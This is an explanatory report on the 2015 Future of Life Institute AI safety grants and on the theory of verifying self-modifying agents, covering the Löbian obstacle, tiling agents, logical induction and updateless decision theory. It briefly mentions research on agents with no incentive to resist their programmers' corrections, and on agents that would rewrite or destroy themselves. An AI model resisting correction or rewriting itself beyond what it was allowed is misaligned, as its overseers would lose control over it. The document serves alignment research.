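# Verifying self-modifying agents and verifying learned models: two ideas in the 2015 AI safety grants and the origins of neural network verification

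## The 2015 grants and what "verification" meant in each

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets an exact statement of what the system must do. Engineers have applied it for decades to hardware, operating systems and flight software. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation that works on risks to humanity's survival, gave out its first round of grants for research on AI safety. Three of the projects had "verification" or "verifying" in their titles, but the word did not mean the same thing in each. One researcher wanted an agent to prove that its own replacement would be safe. Others wanted proofs about the code that does the learning, or about a vehicle controlled by an AI system, and a further group wanted limits on how badly a trained model can go wrong. Around 2017 researchers began to publish tools that prove properties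 of neural networks. Whether the grants are connected to those tools depends first on what each grant was for.

### The program and its money

The program grew out of a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation afterwards, according to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. An open letter published the same month called for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, set out the agenda behind the letter. Russell is a co-author of a standard AI textbook, Tegmark was FLI's president, and Dewey helped to run the grant competition. By the time *AI Magazine* published a lightly revised version under the same title in late 2015, the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures.

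FLI's call for proposals, the *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), linked the grants to the letter. Communications of the ACM reported a planned total of $6 million, with $100,000 to $500,000 for most projects. Nearly 300 applicants responded. Open Philanthropy's staff read the first-round applications, concluded that $6 million would not cover the good ones, and added $1,186,000. On July 1, 2015, FLI named 37 winning teams.

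The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published two different totals for the grants. In its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, FLI planned to award "about $7 million". Its later program page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients. The first figure combines up to $6 million from Musk with $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, for a total of $7,186,000. (The headline's $11 million combines Musk's full $10 million with the same contribution.) That was the planned total, and the grant pages list amounts "recommended", while the $6.5 million is what FLI later reported as awarded. FLI does not explain the difference, but a rule that Open Philanthropy describes could easily have produced it. Musk's money had to be paid out in three equal yearly parts of $2 million, so projects that ran for only one or two years left some of the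 later money unclaimed. Open Philanthropy's grant and some revised budgets reduced the problem, though perhaps not completely.

These were small grants. Of the recommended total, $1.5 million went to one centre at Oxford and about $450,000 to conferences and education, leaving roughly $5 million for everything else. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy found that many of them ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. It had also grown more worried about proposals that address safety in name while the researchers carry on with work they would have done anyway. Both points matter for any claim about what the program caused, because a grant of this size can pay for part of someone's time, and the resulting paper may also have had other causes.

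### Some basic terms

An agent is a system that perceives its environment and acts in it. A self-modifying agent can rewrite its own program or build a replacement, and the resulting agent is called its successor. A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do or must never do. Testing checks whether a system meets its specification on some inputs, while a formal proof shows that it does so on every input the specification covers, including those nobody thought to test.

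The difference is easiest to see on a trained model, that is, a function whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) come from fitting data. Many neural networks build such functions out of a very simple part, the ReLU, which is the function max(0, x): it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with one input and three ReLUs:

f(x) = 100·max(0, x − 0.30) − 200·max(0, x − 0.31) + 100·max(0, x − 0.32)

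Suppose the specification is that f(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. A tester who tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets zero every time and passes the network. But the network violates the specification, because f(0.31) = 1. The ReLUs switch on at 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, so the function is a straight line between each point and the next in the list 0, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 1. A straight line over an interval is highest at one of its ends, so checking these five points is enough to find the function's maximum. If the limit had been 1, the same five evaluations would have proved that the network meets it.

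The step from 0.30 to 0.31 also illustrates an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In image recognition, the change can be too faint for a person to see.

The rest of this report also distinguishes the learning software, which is the code that trains a model or computes with it, from the trained model, which is the result of training. Code with no bugs can still return the function above, for instance when no training example lies between 0.30 and 0.32.

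### What the priorities document asked for

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided the technical work on robust AI into four areas. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't still behave in unwanted ways ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing manipulation by outsiders, and control means ensuring that people can still correct a system once it is running.

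The distinction between verification and validity matters most here. A verification theorem about an agent has the form: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The theorem can be correct and the agent still harmful, because φ is false in the real world or ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and that can empty its own container, will satisfy ψ by endlessly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. No proof can fix this, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

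Russell, Dewey and Tegmark were less strict about what counts as verification. The list of four areas uses the word "prove", but a page later they define verification as any methods that "yield high confidence" that a system will satisfy a set of formal constraints, which includes much besides proof. FLI's longer companion document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, goes further and raises the possibility that software engineering standards are the best way to get such confidence in large, complex systems. An applicant could therefore offer statistics or systematic testing and still be answering the call.

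The agenda contains several requests for learning systems that are easy to confuse. One is for statistical guarantees. The standard guarantee, called "probably approximately correct", is that with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training examples, the model's error rate on new examples from the same source is at most ε. Russell and his co-authors complained that these bounds mostly hold in unrealistic settings and need far too much data. A textbook case shows how much data they can need. If training selects, from a finite set H of possible models, one that fits all the examples, then (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for the guarantee. For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, ln|H| is about 22 million, so even a 1 percent error rate calls for about 2.2 billion examples by this formula. The guarantee also limits only the average error. The three-ReLU network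 above exceeds its limit on exactly 1 percent of the interval from 0 to 1, so it would satisfy a bound of ε = 0.01 if inputs are spread evenly.

The three also asked for proof that a piece of software implements the learning algorithm its programmers intended. They called this a "standard problem" that underlies all the others. They then briefly mentioned that some work existed on verifying neural network applications and cited three references, including a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella on verifying artificial neural networks. So the idea of proving things about a neural network was in print, and in the agenda, before FLI had funded anyone.

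The long-term part of the document places strong guarantees for machine learning under validity and refers to them as already highlighted in the short-term validity section. That section does not discuss them; the passage is under verification. The later *AI Magazine* version drops the sentence that asks for methods of making strong statements about the performance of learning algorithms, but keeps the reference back to it. This is probably an editing slip, but it fits a field that had not decided whether a limit on a model's errors was a kind of verification.

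Self-modifying systems appear only among the long-term priorities, as a verification topic "distinctive to long-term concerns". The authors asked how anyone could verify a system that modifies or improves itself, possibly many times in succession. They pointed out that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, gain assurance about another system much like itself. They left open whether there was a way around this, and cited a 2014 report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the theory of advanced AI.

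Physical systems pose a further difficulty because a proof is about a mathematical model, and someone has to connect that model to the actual machine. On this problem, the agenda cited André Platzer's book on systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Fallenstein and Platzer both later won grants.

### What each grant proposed to verify

Six of the grants bear most directly on the two ideas, proof about a successor and guarantees about a learned model.

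| Investigator | Amount recommended | Object | Property | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | $36,750 | Toy agent that modifies itself | The successor takes only safe actions | Machine-checked proof |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Idealised models of very capable agents | Among others, no incentive to resist correction | Mathematical theory and toy models |
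| Alex Aiken, Stanford | $100,813 | Code of probabilistic inference algorithms | The code obeys the laws of probability | Formal proof kept with the code |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160 | Learning algorithms and the models they produce | Acceptable performance under changed conditions; failures do not pass unnoticed | Statistical guarantees and checks during operation |
| André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | $200,000 | Vehicles, aircraft and robots with AI-based control | Physical safety, such as avoiding collisions | Formal proof with a software tool |
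| Bas Steunebrink, IDSIA (Switzerland) | $196,650 | System that modifies itself as it gains experience | It keeps to the constraints imposed on it | Tests against experience |

Together they come to $1,039,373, about a sixth of the $6.5 million.

Kumar was a PhD student, and his grant was by far the smallest of the six. His project was titled "Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning", according to a profile on FLI's site (Revathi Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar*). He started from an agent that improves itself by doing AI research. Before it changes anything, such an agent ought to know that the modified version will take only safe actions. It cannot find this out by simulating that version, because it cannot predict the actions of a more capable agent in detail. It has to reason about its successor abstractly, which runs into what researchers call the Löbian obstacle,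 the fact that a consistent proof system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Several partial solutions existed on paper. Kumar proposed to build them in a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions and proofs and a machine checks each step. He wanted partly to find out what the existing tools lacked.

The abstract of the MIRI grant does not list trust in a successor among its topics, even though Fallenstein had co-written the report that the priorities document cites on this problem, and the grant was nearly seven times the size of Kumar's. *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (Revathi Kumar, 2016) reproduces the abstract. Fallenstein planned to work on four topics: corrigible agents, which have no incentive to resist their programmers' corrections; embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about; cooperation between agents; and ontology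 identification, the problem of finding, inside an agent's own model of the world, the things that a goal refers to.

The separation is not clean, because some of the mathematics was bound to be shared. An embedded agent has to reason about itself, and Fallenstein also co-wrote a 2014 paper on cooperation between programs that relies on Löb's theorem, the result behind the obstacle. Still, of these six proposals, only the one for $36,750 had proof about a successor as its stated purpose.

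Steunebrink started from the same worry but reached the opposite conclusion. The Future of Life Institute's program page reproduces the abstract of *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)*, his project at a Swiss AI laboratory. In it he gave three reasons against relying on proof: the assumptions are too idealised, Löb's theorem makes a self-modifying system lose trust in its future selves step by step, and finding a modification that is both useful and provably good requires either great foresight or a hopeless search. He wanted systems that make very small, reversible changes and keep those that experience bears out. This counts as verification, if at all, only under the looser of the two definitions. The program funded both views, and Steunebrink received more than five times as much as the student who wanted to implement the proof-based approach.

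Aiken's title, "Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems", is the most likely to mislead readers who know the later literature, because "deep" refers to the mathematics, not to deep learning. He argued in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* that AI software with programming errors often seems to "degrade gracefully". An ordinary program with a bug often crashes or prints nonsense, while a learning program with a bug may just learn somewhat worse, which makes the bug hard to find by testing. He proposed to write down what each algorithm must compute and prove that the code computes it.

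The planned examples were four methods of inference in probabilistic graphical models, which represent many uncertain quantities and the dependencies between them. Each method needs its own definition of correctness. The junction tree algorithm should return the exact probabilities that the model implies. Gibbs sampling draws random samples, and the most one can prove is that their distribution approaches the right one as sampling continues. Mean field and loopy belief propagation are approximate, so the theorem has to be about the approximation they are meant to compute. In all four cases the probabilistic model is given beforehand, and Aiken promised only that the algorithm would reason correctly from that model, even if the model describes the world badly. Nothing in the abstract concerns the weights of a trained network.

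Platzer's Future of Life Institute grant, *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems*, had the most conventional kind of verification and the most mature tool. People had already used KeYmaera, his program for proving the safety of systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion, on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. That analysis had taken what the abstract calls "non-negligible effort", which was worthwhile because of ACAS X's worldwide impact. Platzer asked for money to reduce the effort so that this kind of safety analysis would spread to more AI-based systems. He wanted to verify the whole moving system, with an AI component making some of the decisions.

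Liang came closest to the errors of trained models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* he began with the assumption that a model will meet the same conditions in use as in training, which fails as soon as a sensor blacks out or users change their habits. One part of his answer was minimax optimisation. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss small on one distribution of data; Liang proposed to pick them so that the worst case over a whole family of distributions is small:

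minimise over θ the maximum, over distributions P in the family, of the expected loss of θ under P

He added methods for inferring the hidden process behind the data, and run-time tests that trigger a fallback when an assumption fails. This kind of guarantee covers a model's average performance under the worst distribution in the family. It would rule out a small change to a single input flipping the answer only if the family were chosen to include such changes, which the abstract does not mention.

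Two further grantees each addressed part of what later became the standard problem. Fuxin Li wrote about deep convolutional networks, the usual kind for recognising images, and cited the recent finding that imperceptible changes to the pixels raise their error rate considerably. He planned to address this with confidence estimates, based on how far a new image lies from the kind of data on which the network works well, and offered no proofs. Stefano Ermon wanted guarantees, "certificates" of accuracy as in formal verification, but for algorithms for reasoning about probabilities, and the abstract does not mention neural networks.

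None of these eight investigators proposed to prove that a neural network with fixed weights gives an acceptable output for every input in some region, although the agenda they were answering cited Pulina and Tacchella's paper. The way the competition was run may have contributed. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was under-represented among the winners and suspected that modest budgets were part of the reason. FLI had advised finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the two rounds.

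## Proving that a successor agent is safe

Ramana Kumar's $36,750 grant dealt with a problem that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had set out in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent has a theory T, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. The problem arises when the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. In the most natural version of the set-up, the agent can't approve the successor, although one would expect it to be able to, since anyone who was happy to run the first agent should be happy to run the second.

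A design "tiles" if agents with that design approve successors that share it, like a tile repeated across a floor. The 2013 draft is about which designs tile, and most of the later work covers the same question under weaker assumptions.

### What the agent knows about its successor

As Kumar pointed out, an agent can't foresee in detail what a more capable successor will do, so it can't prove the successor's actions safe one at a time. In *Vingean Reflection*, a report MIRI released in January 2015, Fallenstein and Soares studied how an agent could still reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who argued that writers can't work out in detail what a character much cleverer than they are would do.

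Standard planning methods avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can work out all its future choices before it acts. Backward induction, for example, starts with the last decision and works back to the present. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report from a MIRI summer workshop, defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose an action without having fully planned its later ones. Any agent with limited computing power must be Vingean to some degree. Such an agent has to reason about its successor from the rule the successor follows, without knowing which actions the rule will produce.

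### Where the argument breaks

Let b be any action that the successor might take. The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. If the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So if the successor takes action b, then b is safe.

If the agent can prove line 3 for every b, it can approve the successor. Line 1 follows from the successor's program. Line 2 is harder to prove. People who use a theory normally believe its theorems, but the agent has to prove line 2 inside T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits when it can.

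Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Write □P for the statement, expressed in arithmetic, that T proves P. Löb's theorem is then:

if T proves (□P → P), then T proves P

In other words, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for a P that T proves anyway. The proof uses the same trick as Gödel's. For any P one can construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to (□L → P). Informally, L is the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then P". Assume that T proves □P → P, and continue like this:

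1. Suppose T has a proof of L. Checking a proof is a finite computation, so T also proves □L.
2. L amounts to □L → P. Together with □L this gives P, so a proof of L would yield a proof of P. One can formalise this reasoning in T, which means that T proves □L → □P.
3. By assumption T proves □P → P. Chaining the two, T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it proves □L, and by step 3 it proves P.

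Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. The statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. So any theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

When P is "b is safe", the agent can prove line 2 for a particular b only if T already proves that b is safe, which is the case-by-case check that the agent was trying to avoid. If T proved line 2 for every b, it would prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, and the safety rule would exclude nothing. This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent's designers can see that line 2 is true because they believe T is sound (everything it proves is true), but the agent can use only proofs in T.

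*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a formal model of the argument. Its agent has a fallback policy, which could be as simple as doing nothing, and an untrusted component called the suggester. An action counts as safe if its expected utility (its average value, weighted by probability) is at least that of the fallback. For each observation, the suggester may propose an action together with a formal proof that the action is safe in this sense. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise follows the fallback policy.

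Suppose the proposed action is to install a new agent with the same architecture. Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove two facts about the environment, that the action installs the new agent and that the new fallback would do at least as well as the old one. The agent then needs to show only that its successor does at least as well as the successor's own fallback. This is trivial if the successor uses that fallback, but if it acts on a valid proof, the agent needs line 2 again. If T proved line 2 for all actions, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which is absurd because it makes the fallback the worst of all policies.

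### A chain of weaker theories

Adding line 2 to the theory as a new axiom partly solves the problem. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every statement P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. For every statement P, each theory after T₀ can prove that if the theory below it proves P, then P. By Löb's theorem, no theory in the sequence can prove this about itself for every P unless it is inconsistent.

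| Agent | Acts on proofs in | Has axioms that vouch for | Next successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₃ | T₃ | T₂ | A₂ |
| A₂ | T₂ | T₁ | A₁ |
| A₁ | T₁ | T₀ | A₀ |
| A₀ | T₀ | none of these | none of this kind |

Suppose these agents control a tank, and "safe" means that the pressure stays below 10 bar. A₃ reads A₂'s program and sees that A₂ will turn a valve only if T₂ proves that the pressure will stay below 10 bar. The axioms of T₃ imply that whatever T₂ proves is true. So A₃ can prove that A₂ will never turn a valve in a way that brings the pressure to 10 bar, without knowing which valves A₂ will turn or when. A₂ can approve A₁ by the same argument, and A₁ can approve A₀. The chain ends at A₀, which can't approve another agent that acts on proofs in T₀. A₀ can still turn valves when T₀ proves that it is safe to do so, and it could install a replacement that relies on a much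 weaker theory.

Fallenstein and Soares use T₇ as their example, which allows seven rewrites, and they find the result unsatisfactory. The main problem is that every successor has to accept fewer proofs than its parent, although successors were meant to be improvements. The limit on rewrites matters less, since a designer could start at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀. The chain isn't logically risky, because its consistency follows from the existence of a certain very large infinite set, which logicians usually assume when they want to show that ZFC is consistent.

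The same obstacle affects an older design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. In the 2014 paper's terms, it is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine. It can't prove that a new machine with the same theory will be consistent. It must also prove that rewriting is better than staying as it is, but it can't rule out that it is itself inconsistent. An inconsistent verifier accepts proofs of anything, so by luck it might accept the best possible policy. The machine therefore can't prove that any other action is strictly better than staying as it is.

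### What goes wrong with too much trust

Fallenstein and Soares use an example called the procrastination paradox to show why it is dangerous to simply stipulate that an agent trusts its successor. An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Because it trusts its next self, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it can safely wait. Each later self reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

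An agent can make this mistake without using formal logic if it trusts its successor's reasoning enough. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the mistake because it can't prove that its successor's proofs are correct, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. The obstacle protects the agent in this case, so any fix has to let the agent justify harmless rewrites without also letting it justify endless delay.

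One repair is for the agent to trust its successor's proofs only for one class of statements. Fallenstein showed in 2013 that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is enough to satisfy line 2 for statements of the form "for every time t, the pressure at time t is below 10 bar", where a computer can check each single case. Suppose U₂ proves such a statement and the statement is false. Then the pressure reaches 10 bar at some time, and U₂ can prove that too, by direct calculation, so U₂ is inconsistent. Since U₁ proves that U₂ is consistent, U₁ can conclude that any such statement U₂ proves is true. An agent that uses U₁ can therefore approve one that uses U₂, which can approve one that uses U₃, and so on without end.

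The restriction also removes the agent's reason to put off pressing the button. "At some time the button gets pressed" isn't a statement of the allowed form, because no single moment could refute it, and a consistent theory can prove false statements of that kind. The agent therefore can't rely on its successor's proof that someone will press the button later.

Many goals don't have the required form at first sight. Fallenstein and Soares show how to convert one important type, a total of rewards over an infinite future in which later rewards count for less. Let uₜ be the reward at step t after the proposed action, vₜ the reward at step t after the fallback, both between 0 and 1, and let γₜ be the weight of step t, where the weights have a finite sum. The claim that the proposed action is at least as good overall is equivalent to the claim that, for all m and n,

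(γ₀u₀ + … + γₘuₘ) + (sum of all weights after step m) ≥ γ₀v₀ + … + γₙvₙ

The second term on the left is the most that the proposed action could still earn after step m. If the rewards, the weights and the total weight are computable fractions, a computer can check the inequality for any particular m and n, so the whole claim has the right form.

However, the agent can never approve an exact copy of itself, only an agent that uses the next theory in the sequence. According to the MIRI workshop report, most logical agents with a strict safety requirement would choose to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in future. The report adds that agents built on an infinite sequence of theories avoid this by having "children", but would choose to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code, because they can't approve exact copies.

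### Counting steps: parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein also proposed a different repair. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described it in their 2013 draft as parametric polymorphism, and MIRI's researchers later called it model polymorphism. It lets the agent keep the same theory. Add to T a symbol κ for a whole number (0, 1, 2 and so on) that nobody specifies, and for every statement P(κ) add this axiom:

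if κ > 0 and T proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1)

T's new axioms state that each of its theorems is true when κ is lowered by one. Adding these axioms is safe for any value of κ. If κ is 0, they require nothing, so they hold. If all of T's axioms are true when κ is 5, then so are its theorems, which is what the new axioms require when κ is 6. The same step works for every number.

To use the theory, the agent defines "safe" as "no harm in the next κ steps". It considers spending one step on building a successor that acts only on proofs in T. If κ is 0, there is nothing to show. If κ is greater than 0, the agent checks directly that the building step does no harm. The successor then takes some action b for which T proves "no harm in the κ steps that begin with b". By the axiom, there will be no harm in the κ − 1 steps that begin with b. Together with the building step, these make up the next κ steps,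 so T proves that building the successor is safe. The successor has the same theory and the same definition of safety, so it can approve its own successor in the same way. Since κ could be any number, the argument sets no limit on the number of generations.

The button problem doesn't arise here either. If the goal is "someone presses the button within κ steps of now", waiting fails when κ is 0, so the agent can't prove that waiting is acceptable.

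But the workshop report describes two other situations where the lost step matters. In the first, an agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent knows that the copy takes only provably safe actions, and it would save a lot of computing by choosing the same action. With polymorphism it can't, because the copy's proof about κ steps gives the agent a guarantee for only κ − 1. In the second, the agent proves a difficult result, runs out of memory and writes the result in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the result, but not that the result is true.

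Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should be willing to act on "T proves P", or on "T proves that T proves P", and so on, just as it would act on P. This solves the notebook problem but not the copy problem or the original obstacle, because an agent watching its copy can't tell how many layers of "T proves" preceded the conclusion. One reader of the report doubted that an agent should imitate its copy. If a perfect predictor told the agent that it was about to take some action, the agent could infer that the action must be safe and then take it, whatever it was. The author replied by adding the condition that the copy must have made the decision by itself.

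These puzzles are far from engineering, but they show how narrow the solutions are. Although polymorphism and the consistency-based sequence both avoid the obstacle and the procrastination paradox, neither gives an agent the everyday confidence in its own past and present reasoning that its designers have in theirs.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Since the trouble comes from claims that proofs are certainly correct, researchers tried to replace certainty with probability. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász did this in a 2013 draft. Its purpose, according to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, was to let an AI build successors that trust as much mathematics as the AI itself does. Their system assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities, and it follows this rule:

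if the probability of P lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it lies strictly between a and b

The system therefore knows its own probabilities to any degree of precision, though not exactly. This gap prevents the usual paradoxes. An example is the sentence G, "the probability of G is below one half". If G's probability were below one half, the system would be certain of that, and hence of G, which contradicts the low probability. If it were above one half, the system would be certain that G is false, which is also a contradiction. So G has a probability of exactly one half. The system is certain that the value is within any given margin of one half, however small, but not whether it is slightly below one half.

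Fallenstein found that this system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based systems. According to the workshop report, nobody knew whether it avoided the Löbian obstacle. The system is also impossible to run in practice.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, was more successful. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, traces it to two earlier methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or disproved. One kept the probabilities consistent with known logical relations, so claims known to exclude each other never got probabilities that added up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns. For example, after seeing many digits of π, it gave a distant digit the same chance of being 5 as of being 3. The simple versions of the two methods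 were incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

A logical inductor revises its probabilities for sentences day by day. These probabilities can be treated as prices, so a probability of 0.7 is the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The defining requirement is that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. One consequence is a form of self-trust. If the inductor today assumes that its probability for P will be above 90 percent on some chosen later date, then under that assumption it gives P a probability of at least roughly 90 percent, and the error disappears as the inductor runs for longer. This is close to a probabilistic version of line 2, and Löb's theorem doesn't forbid it.

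However, the guarantee holds only in the long run. It doesn't limit how long the error takes to become small, and the early probabilities can be almost anything. It also covers only beliefs, so an agent that trusts its successor's beliefs still needs a reason to think that the successor will act well on them, which requires a theory of decisions.

### Does a reliable agent need proofs?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers (four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts) to assess three MIRI papers. One was about building self-trust into a proof assistant, and several reviewers questioned whether the obstacle it addressed mattered.

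One of the two thought there were easier ways around the obstacle. The designers could add enough trust axioms for any finite number of successors, as in the chain above, or give the agent separate modules that it could improve one at a time. Soares answered that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He accepted that the finite chain helps "in a sense", but said that nobody at MIRI was planning to run such agents while refusing to set a large finite limit on the number of successors. They studied the obstacle because the best existing models of reasoning couldn't handle self-reference, and they hoped that studying this symptom would lead them to the cause. That is a reasonable defence of the research topic, but it implies that the obstacle alone would not stop an engineer who already had a proof-based agent and needed a million safe rewrites.

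The same reviewer doubted that such agents would exist, and expected real systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it was useful. Soares replied that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that wouldn't work even in theory, the approximation probably won't work well either. The procrastination paradox gives this some support, since it appeared in a system that used probabilities. But the reply assumes that practical reasoning approximates proof-based self-trust, and it could instead approximate something like logical induction, where the obstacle doesn't appear in the same form.

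Soares conceded to the other sceptical reviewer that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that well-founded probabilistic reasoning wouldn't have the same difficulties, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He saw the real disagreement as being over how hard it would be to make a very capable system safe without a deep understanding of how it reasons, which he expected to be harder than the reviewers did. He was also more hopeful than they were that basic research could influence which kind of system comes first.

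The best argument for proof is that small risks add up. If each of a million rewrites carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving system to use formal logic when it needs very high confidence in a formal property of a successor's source code, although they consider logic a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. Proof would remove one source of error from each rewrite, but it would not prevent hardware faults or correct a system's mistaken beliefs about the world. Steunebrink also started from this obstacle but decided to rely on experience instead of proof.

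A proof of safety also requires a definition of safety. In the 2014 model, this definition comes from a function that gives the expected utility of every action after every observation. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent has a definition of this function in the language of set theory, but they don't say how to write it. They note that the function contains essentially the agent's whole model of its environment. If safety is defined as "no worse than doing nothing", the comparison still depends on the expected utilities that the function gives. When the function is badly chosen, like the robot vacuum cleaner's goal, even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle won't help.

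The agent may not need to be able to rewrite everything. A reader who commented on *seeking collaborators*, a post about Abram Demski's later work on tiling, considered the obstacle important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but was more enthusiastic about research that keeps the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and lets the part below it become very powerful. Such an agent would never need to approve a new version of its own verifier. This approach is less general but makes the proof much easier, which seems worthwhile for a system that people intend to keep supervising.

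### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

MIRI's researchers came to treat self-trust as one part of a broader subject, embedded agency. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles for agents that have to fit their model of the world inside that world and reason about themselves as physical things. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to tiling. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 remark that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches proofs that some probabilistic agents tile, which Armstrong had not shown for any.

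Under one definition that doesn't mention proof, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't choose to modify that version when given the opportunity. Ordinary decision rules fail this test in some situations. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so a standard agent refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the motive for this rewrite by having the agent take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

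In Dai's second version of the theory, an agent chooses a complete policy, one action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the environment rewards only its outward behaviour and not how it reaches its decisions. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen all its actions doesn't have to decide whether to trust a successor whose actions it can't foresee.

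In the first version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time and stays uncertain about the rest. This is closer to the original problem, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red too. An agent with this weakness has a good reason to rewrite itself, so a tiling theorem must exclude such cases. Demski and colleagues first do this by assuming that the agent's own choices never fall into such traps, and then criticise the assumption as unjustifiable.

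Their best theorem replaces it with assumptions about what the agent knows of its own decision procedure. The argument compares a self-modification, which forces one particular future choice, with the same outward behaviour without the modification. Forcing a particular choice is worth no more than forcing the best one, and forcing the best one is worth no more than leaving the later self to find it, if the agent is right to believe that the later self will choose well. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same procedure, so it can leave that self alone. This meets the original problem's requirement that the agent need not know which action it will take later.

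The main difficulty is that the agent must believe its later self will choose well. The theorem requires the agent to know or overestimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem covers only modifications that change a single future choice and don't lead to further modifications. The researchers call their results mathematical sketches and expect even the improved theorems they hope to get from logical induction to be "woefully unrealistic".

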